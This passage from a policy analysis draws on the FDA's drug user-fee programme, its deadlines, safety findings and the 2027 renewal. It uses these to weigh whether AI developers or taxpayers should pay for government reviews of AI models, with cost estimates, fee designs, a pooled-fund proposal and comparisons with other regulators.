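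The best-known evidence that they did comes from Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*. They suspected that reviewers close to a deadline would approve some drugs that they would otherwise have studied for longer. They found that once the deadlines existed, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

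| Later problem | Odds, compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are very wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The true effect on withdrawals could be small or enormous, and moving a few drugs from one group to the other would change the estimate substantially.

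The FDA criticized the study on this point. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. FDA staff then wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the link was no longer statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and stood by their main conclusion. The exchange weakened the study's headline numbers but did not settle whether the link is real.

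Later work on other data has mostly supported a weaker version of the claim. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and new co-authors, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them (71) had a safety problem after approval, meaning a withdrawal, a new black box warning or a public safety notice from the FDA. Drugs approved close to their deadline had these problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a range of 1.19 to 3.05. This estimate is much smaller than the one in the 2008 study, but more precise.

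The pattern could appear even if the deadline did no harm. Reviewers with doubts about a drug tend to use all the time available, so riskier drugs would pile up near the deadline. Downing and colleagues' results are at least partly consistent with this, since drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, probably the easy cases, had fewer problems than the rest. The 2012 paper offers some contrary evidence. It used records of the FDA's outside advisory committees and concluded that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review.

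Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992 are weaker still. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) covers 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after PDUFA got a new black box warning or left the market, against 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. But the FDA also became quicker to add warnings after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, which would raise the later figure even if the drugs were just as safe. Berndt and colleagues counted only withdrawals and found no statistically significant difference between the two periods.

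Deadlines probably do some harm when reviewers are short of time, but probably less than the 2008 study suggested. None of this research shows that the fees themselves made drugs less safe. Congress tied the deadlines to the fees, but it could have imposed the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency, which would have had fewer people to meet them.

### Do the fees give drug companies influence?

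Kennedy repeated a common criticism in a 2024 article, writing that the fees give the industry control of the FDA's funding. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a consumer newsletter from the advocacy group Public Citizen, goes further, arguing that the industries the FDA regulates have captured it since 1992 and that Congress should replace the fees with public money. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden, also said in 2022 that he wished all the funding came from taxpayers, according to Roll Call's *Targeting FDA user fees would leave agency gutted, experts say* (2025).

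A company can't simply buy an approval with its fee. It pays when it submits an application and doesn't get the money back if the FDA turns the drug down. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace in *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee pays for timely reviews and more reviewers, but "It does not buy yes." Four-fifths of the fee money comes from products on sale, but the FDA fixes the total before dividing it up, so an extra approved drug mainly lowers the fee on all the others rather than raising the agency's income.

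A more serious worry is what the companies can get as a group when the programme is renewed. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 meetings with industry representatives between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026 about the renewal due in 2027. In almost the same period, there were three with patient groups and other outsiders, roughly the monthly minimum that the law requires. Many of the industry meetings were small working groups on technical subjects such as factory inspections, so the count exaggerates the difference in access. Still, companies could make proposals and counterproposals on how quickly the FDA works, what it spends and how the trigger operates, while patient groups mostly commented.

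The deal that came out of those talks seems to reflect more than the industry's wishes. The log shows that the FDA made its own proposals, including an "America First" discount for companies that run early trials in the United States. The agency must also publish minutes of the meetings within 30 days, according to American Action Forum, and take public comments before it sends the deal to Congress.

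Dependence on the money may matter more than anybody's access to meetings. An agency that pays most of its reviewers from fees can't let the fees lapse, which gives the companies some leverage even if they never threaten anything. The fees have also influenced which parts of the FDA grew. For the first ten years, the law barred the agency from spending them on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the money paid for faster approvals. Congress began to relax that rule in 2002. The Government Accountability Office found that the requirement to keep up public spending on drug review also contributed to cuts in staff and money for the FDA's other work.

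Kennedy also objected that the fees keep small firms out. The waiver partly addresses this, since a small company's first application can be free. A second application costs $4.6 million unless the drug is for a rare disease or the FDA grants another exemption. According to RAPS, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in July 2025 that he wanted lower fees for the same reason, but that having a programme that works well was a higher priority.

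The usual reply to these criticisms is that nobody has offered another source of money. Mark McClellan, FDA commissioner under President George W. Bush, told Roll Call that Congress would find it hard to agree on the new appropriations needed to replace the fees, and that losing the money would make decisions slower and less clear. Howard Sklamberg, a former FDA official, added that many people would object to taxpayers paying for reviews that can earn a company billions of dollars. RAPS reported that researchers at Yale wanted to reform the fees rather than end them, because layoffs and proposed budget cuts had left the FDA with little else to rely on.

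### The push to end the fees, and the renewal due in 2027

Kennedy's appointment as health secretary in 2025 made abolishing the fees look possible for the first time in decades. Grossman told Roll Call that March that there was now a significant risk of very different fee programmes, or none at all. In December the National Law Review article, by a law firm, attributed a proposal to eliminate the fees to the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Kennedy chairs. It noted that the commission's report neither proposed another way to fund the FDA nor estimated the effects of removing the fees.

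By then the administration was already negotiating a renewal. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reported in November that the administration seemed to have put aside its unease about the fees, and its budget requests since then have asked for more fee money. To replace the fees, Congress would have had to appropriate well over $1 billion more a year, while the White House wanted to cut the FDA's appropriation.

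The FDA published the draft deal, known as PDUFA VIII, on 14 August 2026. It would run from October 2027 to September 2032. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) sets out the main changes to the money:

- The base amount would fall by $48.3 million, or about 3%. The FDA expects to save $56.0 million through administrative efficiencies and would spend $7.8 million on additional staff.
- An outside contractor would look for further savings, which could reduce the fees from fiscal 2030.
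- An application would pay half the fee if it included data from at least one early (phase 1) trial that is based in the United States and began after 1 October 2027.
- Only companies based in the United States could use the small-business waiver.
- A drug that entered free as a rare-disease treatment would pay half a fee when its maker first sought approval for a common disease.

The discount would not directly cost the FDA money. If the yearly total stayed the same, companies without American trials would pay more to make up the difference. Fees meant to fund reviews would then also reward companies for moving research to the United States, and that might be hard to reverse once companies had planned around it.

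According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the draft would also let the FDA extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion. That could relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and others worry about, since a reviewer with doubts would no longer have to choose among a rushed approval, a rejection and a missed goal.

PhRMA and BIO, the trade groups for large drug makers and biotechnology firms, both support the deal, according to RAPS. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first user-fee agreement in 30 years to be shorter, cost less and provide for less hiring than the one before.

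The public comment period closed on 16 October 2026. The FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress has until the end of September to pass the renewal. Hobbs expects the new Democratic majorities to defend the FDA's normal procedures more firmly, but also to bring up drug prices. A bill that has to pass tends to attract unrelated demands, and BioCentury notes that every recent renewal has taken an unexpected turn.

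The FDA's leadership is also unsettled. Makary left in the spring, and the Senate health committee scheduled a vote for 18 November on his proposed successor, Heidi Overton. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the committee's Republican chairman was undecided.

If Congress misses the deadline, the FDA could spend its reserve for a few months but could not collect new fees. Sklamberg told Roll Call that if the fees ended with nothing to replace them, the effects would be visible quickly, and patients in clinical trials might not get their treatment. That prospect is the main reason to expect Congress to renew the fees, and it leaves Congress little room to choose anything else.

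### Did fee money solve the hiring problem?

Fee money solved the problem at first. The Government Accountability Office found that it let the FDA increase the number of new drug reviewers by 77% in the Act's first eight years. Fees had the same effect on the generic drug programme after 2012. In both cases the FDA had a backlog but no money to hire people to clear it. A steady income for five years at a time let it offer permanent jobs.

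Later, the FDA had the money to hire but still couldn't fill its posts. Federal pay was too low for many doctors and statisticians whom drug companies also wanted, and the hiring process was slow. Congress responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which let the FDA pay scientists more than the normal federal scale. The 2017 fee agreement made hiring one of the FDA's commitments, and the 2022 agreement added money for hiring and retention and required an assessment of both. American Action Forum reports that recruitment, pay and retention were still central concerns at a public meeting on that assessment in September 2025. The group concludes that in several complex fields the supply of reviewers is the limit on the FDA's speed.

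The fees also didn't protect the jobs they funded. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said drug reviewers would keep theirs, but reviewers rely on project managers, policy staff and others who had no such promise. Some reviewers left anyway, even though companies were still paying for a full programme. An administration can cut staff regardless of who pays their salaries, and appropriations triggers don't prevent this because they are based on dollar amounts, not staff numbers.

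The draft renewal reflects both problems. It drops the adjustment for hiring and retention, which Congress created to help the FDA compete for staff. Instead, the FDA would set aside enough fee money to return the programme to its fiscal 2025 staffing level, so the main aim for the next five years is to regain lost staff. The $7.8 million for additional posts would pay for about 22 people if a drug reviewer costs as much as IFP estimates a CAISI employee does.

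American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* calls turnover a central risk to the deal, because better meetings and faster answers need experienced reviewers, statisticians and inspectors. The FDA would have to publish quarterly hiring data and updates on its restaffing. Companies and Congress could then see during the five years, rather than only at the next renewal, whether the agency was using the fees to hire reviewers.

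## Should developers or taxpayers pay for the reviews?

Taxpayers would have to pay most of the cost of reviews, at least for open-weight models, and large AI companies could reasonably pay a smaller share. An evaluator that reviews 60 models a year would cost about $16.4 million to run, or $273,000 a review. If only 20 of the 60 submissions came with a payment, each payer would owe about $818,000, mostly for reviews of models whose developers had paid nothing.

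These sums are small for a government. With the cost of building the tests, the total is at least $41 million, about 0.05% of the $81.1 billion in the Senate's draft bill for CAISI and the agencies that share its subcommittee. Who pays matters more than the amount because it affects how steady the funding is and who can influence the evaluator. It could also determine whether a small developer publishes weights at all.

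### The argument for charging developers

Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies that create a risk and profit from it should pay to check it. They draw on a 1983 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, who pointed out that people engaged in a risky activity usually know more about its dangers than anyone else but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing them. They think that making companies fund independent checks addresses both outsiders' lack of knowledge and the companies' underspending.

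A fee makes developers pay to find out how dangerous their models are, but a flat fee probably gives them no reason to build safer ones. Legal liability or a power to block releases would do more to encourage safer models.

Fee revenue also grows with the number of reviews, whereas Congress sets an appropriation for a whole year. In the earlier example, a 30% rise in submissions, from 60 to 78 a year, was more than six teams could handle. At $273,000 each, the 18 extra submissions would bring in $4.9 million, more than the roughly $2.7 million cost of a seventh team. The agency would still have to find and train the new staff.

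### The argument for public money

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A good test of dangerous capabilities fits that description fairly well. Esposito and Zhang use a simple model to show why private builders spend too little on such tests. A builder receives only a fraction, α, of the benefit to society, and stops spending when

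α × extra benefit to society = extra cost

If the developer captures a share α = 0.2 of the social benefit, it stops spending when another dollar would still bring society $5 of benefit. Society would be better off if the spending continued until another dollar brought only $1. Nobody has measured α, but the argument requires only that it be below 1, which it almost certainly is.

The model is about building tests, but similar reasoning applies to reviews of open-weight models. A hospital, a small firm and a foreign government can all use the finding that a model is safe to download, and the developer can't charge any of them for it. A company that sells access to a closed model can recover more of the review's cost through its prices.

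The other argument for public money is that it would keep assessors independent of developers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues note that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and that agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Developers who hire their own assessors could shop around in the same way. Khan raises the same objection to the yearly audits in OpenAI's blueprint and suggests rotating the auditors or having someone else select them.

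If a government agency is the only evaluator, a developer can't choose a more lenient one, but it might still try to influence the tests. Esposito and Zhang show that a firm gains more from steering a test towards its own strengths as the stakes rise, and that it can do this just by influencing which skills the test includes. A mandatory review would raise the stakes considerably. Companies that also funded the writing of the tests could easily press for narrower ones, so public money matters most for that part of the work.

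Public money doesn't make an evaluator independent of politicians. CAISI's $10 million came months late this year, and White House officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

### Why drug fees don't carry over

Drug companies pay about $1.5 billion a year towards the FDA's reviews and get faster decisions in return. Several features of that arrangement don't exist for open-weight models.

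Patents make it easier for drug companies than for open-weight developers to recover the cost of a review. A drug application costs $4.6 million, but the patent holder can charge high prices for years. An open-weight developer earns nothing when somebody downloads its weights, and other companies can sell access to the same model.

Open-weight developers have other income. DeepSeek and Mistral sell access to their models, and Alibaba has a cloud business. But they have no equivalent of a drug on sale, and the FDA gets four-fifths of its drug fees from drugs on sale.

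Charging these developers also fits poorly with the usual idea of a user fee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees*, the Government Accountability Office says that such fees generally apply to programmes that give "special benefits to identifiable recipients". The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, set out a similar principle in 1987, quoted in its *User Fees* (2023), that the service should directly benefit those who pay.

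Approval lets a drug maker sell something its rivals can't, whereas an open-weight developer gets permission to give its model away, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A compulsory charge on that developer is therefore closer to a tax than a fee. Congress can impose a tax, but it would then make more sense to base the amount on what the developer can afford than on the service it receives.

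Some open-weight developers can't afford to pay much for a review. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights of its OLMo models, and two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus model in 2025. These institutions may have government grants or donations but few sales, and a research grant may not cover a fee of several hundred thousand dollars.

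The FDA can also refuse to review a drug until the company pays, which keeps the drug off the market. If an AI evaluator refused to test a model over an unpaid bill, a developer abroad could still publish the weights untested. The evaluator should therefore test first and bill afterwards.

Drug companies accepted fees because slow reviews cost them money. Whether AI companies would do the same depends on what happens when a review misses its deadline. If developers must keep the weights private until the review ends, an understaffed evaluator costs them money, so they have a reason to fund it. Automatic release at the deadline, as in Gottheimer's bill, removes much of that reason, and some developers might prefer an evaluator with too few staff to finish.

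### What would one review cost?

The calculation uses the six teams from the earlier example and gives each team six people, five specialists and one person for management and security. It also uses IFP's cost of about $350,000 per employee and its allowances for other spending:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 36 employees at $350,000 | $12.60 million |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $1.26 million |
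| Contracts, 10% of staff costs and overhead | $1.39 million |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs and overhead | $1.11 million |
| **Total** | **$16.4 million** |

$16.4 million ÷ 60 reviews ≈ $273,000

$16.4 million ÷ 20 paying submissions ≈ $818,000

Twenty payers is a cautious guess. American and European developers made six of the past year's 19 open-weight releases, and the same share of 60 would be about 19. The number could well be higher because a mandate would also cover closed models, which mostly come from American companies that would pay.

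The computing allowance is only about $18,500 a review. Replacing that with the earlier middle estimate of $65,000 raises the cost to about $319,000 a review, or $957,000 per paying submission if 20 pay.

The one-week screen would lower the cost because an office could manage with four teams, at about $10.9 million a year or $182,000 a model. The office could charge about $73,000 for the screen and another $436,000 for a full review. But it would earn more each time it flagged a model, and developers would suspect it of flagging models for the money. Charging the same average fee for every model would avoid this.

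A bigger problem is that the evaluator's costs barely change when submissions fall. If developers submitted 40 models instead of 60, a fee of $273,000 per model would bring in $10.9 million, leaving a shortfall of about $5.5 million, the cost of two teams. If the evaluator raised its fee to cover the shortfall, a few more developers might not submit.

These figures leave out the cost of building the tests. IFP estimates that a well-funded CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year, before overhead, on developing evaluations and standards. Adding that brings the total to about $41 million, or $683,000 a review, which rises to about $2 million if 20 submissions pay. The development cost doesn't depend on the number of models, so there is no natural way to divide it among them. Much of the work would also come in the early years, when few developers would be paying yet.

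### What should the fee depend on?

Congress could charge developers a fee for each submission, a yearly fee, or a fee based on revenue or training compute. The table applies each method to Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and a university, using the three companies' releases for the year and assuming that the university releases one model.

| Basis | Meta | Mistral | A university | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
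| $273,000 per submission | $273,000 | $273,000 | $273,000 | $1.6 million |
| Yearly fee, shared equally by 20 developers | $818,000 | $818,000 | $818,000 | $818,000 |
| 0.01% of revenue | $16.5 million | $50,000 for every $500 million of revenue | Nothing, if only AI income counts | Unknown, as it doesn't publish accounts |
| $100,000 per 10²⁵ training operations | $380,000 for a model like Llama 3.1 405B | Depends on the compute it reports | $63,000 for a model with 70 billion parameters | $60,000 for a model like Kimi K2.5 |

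The revenue and compute rates are illustrative. The DeepSeek column shows what the company would owe, but an American agency would struggle to collect any of it.

A fee per submission is the easiest to justify because each payment covers one piece of work. But a $273,000 fee would be hard on the university, since it is more than the top salary on the ordinary federal scale. A fee also gives developers a reason to avoid having updates tested. A company that updates its models as often as DeepSeek could save money by describing some updates as minor. The law should at least make the second review free when a developer resubmits a model after fixing a problem.

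A yearly fee removes that incentive and gives the evaluator a steadier income. If all developers pay the same fee, the system favours companies with many models. Mistral would pay as much as Meta, and a university that published one model every three years would also pay in the two years when it had no models reviewed.

A fee based on revenue would match what companies can afford. A charge of 0.01% on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion would pay for all 60 reviews. If Google, Amazon and Nvidia also paid, the rate could be far lower. But most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so the company could fairly complain that the charge had little to do with its models. The evaluator would also depend on a few very rich companies for its funding.

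A revenue threshold can also misclassify universities. A large American research university takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. A law that counted all of that revenue would class the university as a rich developer.

Training compute is more closely related to a model's abilities than revenue is, but it is a poor guide to how much work the evaluation takes. A university that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using every parameter for each token, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the estimate for Kimi K2.5, so a compute-based fee would be about the same for both developers, although Kimi K2.5 is probably much more capable. Evaluators would also have to rely on the developer's own compute figure.

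A yearly fee set in a few bands by AI revenue seems the best of these choices, though DeepSeek could not be made to pay whatever the fee was based on. Meta would be in the top band, Mistral would be in a lower one, and a university would pay nothing.

### Waivers, and who covers them

ACUS advises agencies and Congress to consider whether a fee programme needs waivers, exemptions or reduced rates, and how a fee might change the behaviour of those who pay it. For open weights, the concern is that a fee could lead a small developer to give up on publishing, or to publish somewhere else. Khan describes the audit and review requirements in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth for a start-up that reaches the frontier. She argues that whether they entrench today's leading companies depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

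Waiving the fee for universities, non-profits and companies with little revenue would be cheap, at $2.7 million if ten of the 60 submissions were free. The remaining payers could cover this by paying about $55,000 more each, but the waiver would be a public benefit, so taxpayers seem the better source.

Fee waivers need a rule against abuse, since a large company could avoid fees by funding a non-profit to release its models. Counting affiliates' revenue when deciding who qualifies deals with the obvious cases, but it might miss a donor that has no formal control over the non-profit.

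DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu might not pay. CAISI could still test their published models, but somebody else would have to cover the cost. If American developers did, Meta would be paying for reviews of its Chinese competitors' models as well as its own. If 20 developers paid, about $545,000 of each $818,000 fee would go towards reviews of other developers' models.

Congress could instead charge the American cloud companies that sell access to foreign open-weight models. These companies are subject to American courts, and they earn money from the models even if the developer doesn't. The charge would miss everyone who runs a model on their own computers, and a high charge would push more users to do so.

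### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which companies pay for assessments but have no say over who does them. It would work like this:

1. A law requires companies to pay into a common fund in advance. The amount depends on the expected workload, including the model family, any major changes, the access that assessors need and the complexity of the review. Smaller firms pay less.
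2. A fund administrator collects the money. A separate body decides which IVOs are qualified, and neither the companies nor the IVOs help to govern the fund.
3. IVOs bid for a review by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first checks their expertise, security and staffing, then compares prices among those that qualify. Where several do, it can rotate the work.
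4. The company can object to an assessor because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It can't choose a replacement.
5. The fund pays the assessor for completed stages of work, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect. Payment never depends on the result, and an assessor earns no more for finding more failures.

The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto its use. Another part of the fund would pay for shared methods and training, and for grants to new assessors.

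For open weights, the reserve may be the most useful part because it could pay for retesting a released model when better tools for drawing out its abilities appear. The results would come too late to stop that release, but they could warn defenders and inform the review of the next version.

If every model needed a round of bids, the committee could use up a large part of a 30-day review before anyone had tested anything. It would work better for the fund to sign yearly contracts with several assessors and assign each new model to the next assessor with free staff.

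Kalkar and colleagues want to spare taxpayers the cost of the reviews, but this is harder for open-weight models than for closed ones because so many developers might not pay. They acknowledge that several of the institutions they describe, including the fund administrator, don't exist yet. Some of the group work for AI evaluation organisations, which a fund like this might pay, but the argument for separating payment from the choice of evaluator doesn't depend on who makes it.

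A voluntary fund could start sooner than a mandatory one. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta doesn't hold the members' contracts, and the trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. But the board still needs Meta to add money periodically. Companies could stop paying into a voluntary fund for AI evaluation if they disliked the evaluator's findings.

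### The fees in the Great American AI Act draft

Besides authorising $100 million a year for CAISI, the draft Great American AI Act has a short section on fees, which Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, set out as follows:

- CAISI could charge the IVOs it licenses, and "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates.
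- The fees could recover CAISI's costs under the Act but not exceed them.
- CAISI would set the fees by regulation, after public comment.
- The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could spend it without another vote in Congress and without a yearly time limit.

Developers below the threshold would not pay. Meta would almost certainly pay, and Mistral would pay only if it exceeded both the compute and revenue limits. A university would be exempt mainly because it uses too little compute, since its total revenue might well exceed $500 million. DeepSeek might also be exempt.

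Few companies would share the bill, since Khan counts only about five frontier developers. If they split $100 million equally, each would owe $20 million, more than four times the fee for a drug application. That share would be about 0.01% of Meta's revenue but 4% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold, so CAISI would need to set fees by company size.

Being able to spend the money without another vote would help CAISI keep working through a government shutdown, but it would also weaken Congress's control. According to the Congressional Research Service, a general move from fees to yearly appropriations would probably shift responsibility from the committees that write an agency's laws to those that approve its money. The draft would shift some responsibility the other way, and would have CAISI report its budget each year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce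 Committee.

The fee section has no appropriations trigger, so Congress could use the fees to replace public money. It also leaves unclear whether an appropriation reduces the costs that the fees may recover. The whole CAISI section would expire three years after becoming law, which is little time to write the fee regulation, collect money and recruit specialists from better-paid jobs.

The draft would leave the conflict of interest in the assessments themselves. Large developers would hire their own IVO and could presumably choose among the licensed ones. CAISI would have to confirm that each IVO was independent of the AI industry and require it to report its sources of funding. An IVO that lost a client after a harsh report could pass both checks and still have a reason to be lenient in its next report. Congress could fix this by having CAISI assign IVOs to developers.

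### How other regulators divide the cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gets most of its money from the companies it regulates. By law it must recover about 100% of its yearly budget from fees, apart from certain activities that Congress has excluded, as NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* gives the figures for fiscal 2026:

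| Source | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fees | $630.6 million | 65% |
| Fees for particular services, such as reviewing an application | $188.2 million | 19% |
| Public money for excluded activities | $152.6 million | 16% |
| **Total** | **$971.5 million** | |

Congress still sets the total budget, so the fees determine who pays but not how much the NRC can spend.

The excluded activities are a useful model for AI. The NRC's proposal put them at $152.1 million, including $75.7 million for fee relief, $19.3 million for preparing to regulate advanced reactors and $19.6 million for support related to a reduced hourly rate. Preparing to regulate a new kind of reactor is similar to building tests for a new kind of model, and no single applicant should have to pay for either. Fee relief includes the NRC's exemption for non-profit educational institutions, many of which run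 small research reactors. Universities that publish weights could have the same exemption.

The NRC's reduced rate is one way to help newcomers without charging their competitors more. The agency normally bills $337 an hour for staff time, but bills applicants with advanced reactors only $154. Six people reviewing one AI model for four weeks would work 960 hours, which would cost about $324,000 at the full rate and $148,000 at the reduced one. The full-rate cost is a little above the $273,000 estimated for an AI review, so that estimate looks plausible for expert government work.

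Under hourly billing, an applicant can't know the final cost in advance, and the agency earns more by working slowly. In June the NRC capped many of its licensing and service fees to make costs more predictable (NRC press release, 2026). An AI evaluator could set a fixed price from the start.

Nuclear plants can't move abroad but AI developers can, so an AI evaluator can't rely on yearly fees the way the NRC does. If it tried to collect 84% of a $41 million budget from 20 payers, each would owe about $1.7 million.

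The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, relies on compulsory fees from those companies and from brokers. Congress created the fee in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The PCAOB can take legal action against those that don't pay, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Kalkar and colleagues use it as a model for their fund, but the PCAOB's fee pays for supervising auditors, while each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for compulsory fees, but not for taking the choice of assessor away from the company.

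Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The firm pays whether it or the FCA appoints the expert. Under an AI mandate, the evaluator could order a second review in the same way when a first test gave a worrying or unclear result. The law would have to define the grounds for such an order, since an official could otherwise use the cost to punish a company.

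The Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, an American research body that studies air pollution. One independent committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, so neither funder judges the science. A similar body could build tests for AI models with money from government and developers, which would ease the concern about companies shaping the tests they have to pass.

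### Fees, taxes and a mix compared

In the mixed system described below, taxpayers pay for building the tests and for reviewing models from small, non-profit and non-paying developers. Large companies pay a yearly fee, but the evaluator, not the company, chooses who does the testing. If each of the 20 paying companies contributed $273,000, the ordinary cost of one review, fees would raise about $5.5 million. Taxpayers would cover $10.9 million for the other 40 reviews and at least $24.6 million for building tests, so fees would supply about 13% of the total.

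Congress could increase the share that developers pay by charging the largest companies more, but this would give those companies more influence. Congress would also need to set an appropriations trigger well above CAISI's current $10 million.

| | Fees only | Taxes only | A mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Yearly fees are steady, but fees per review fall when submissions do | Depends on a yearly vote that often comes late | Fees help through a late budget, and public money helps when submissions fall |
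| Growth with workload | Good for fees per review, though hiring takes longer | Poor, since Congress has to approve each increase | Moderate, if fees rise with the number of models |
| Independence | Exposed to the companies, especially if they choose the assessor | Exposed to the White House and Congress | Some exposure to both, but neither controls all the money |
| Burden on small developers | Heavy without waivers, and waivers raise other companies' fees | None | Light, because public money pays for the waivers |
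| Reach abroad | Poor, since foreign developers may not pay | Can pay to test any published weights, but only after release | The same as taxes, with some money from foreign companies that do business in the United States |
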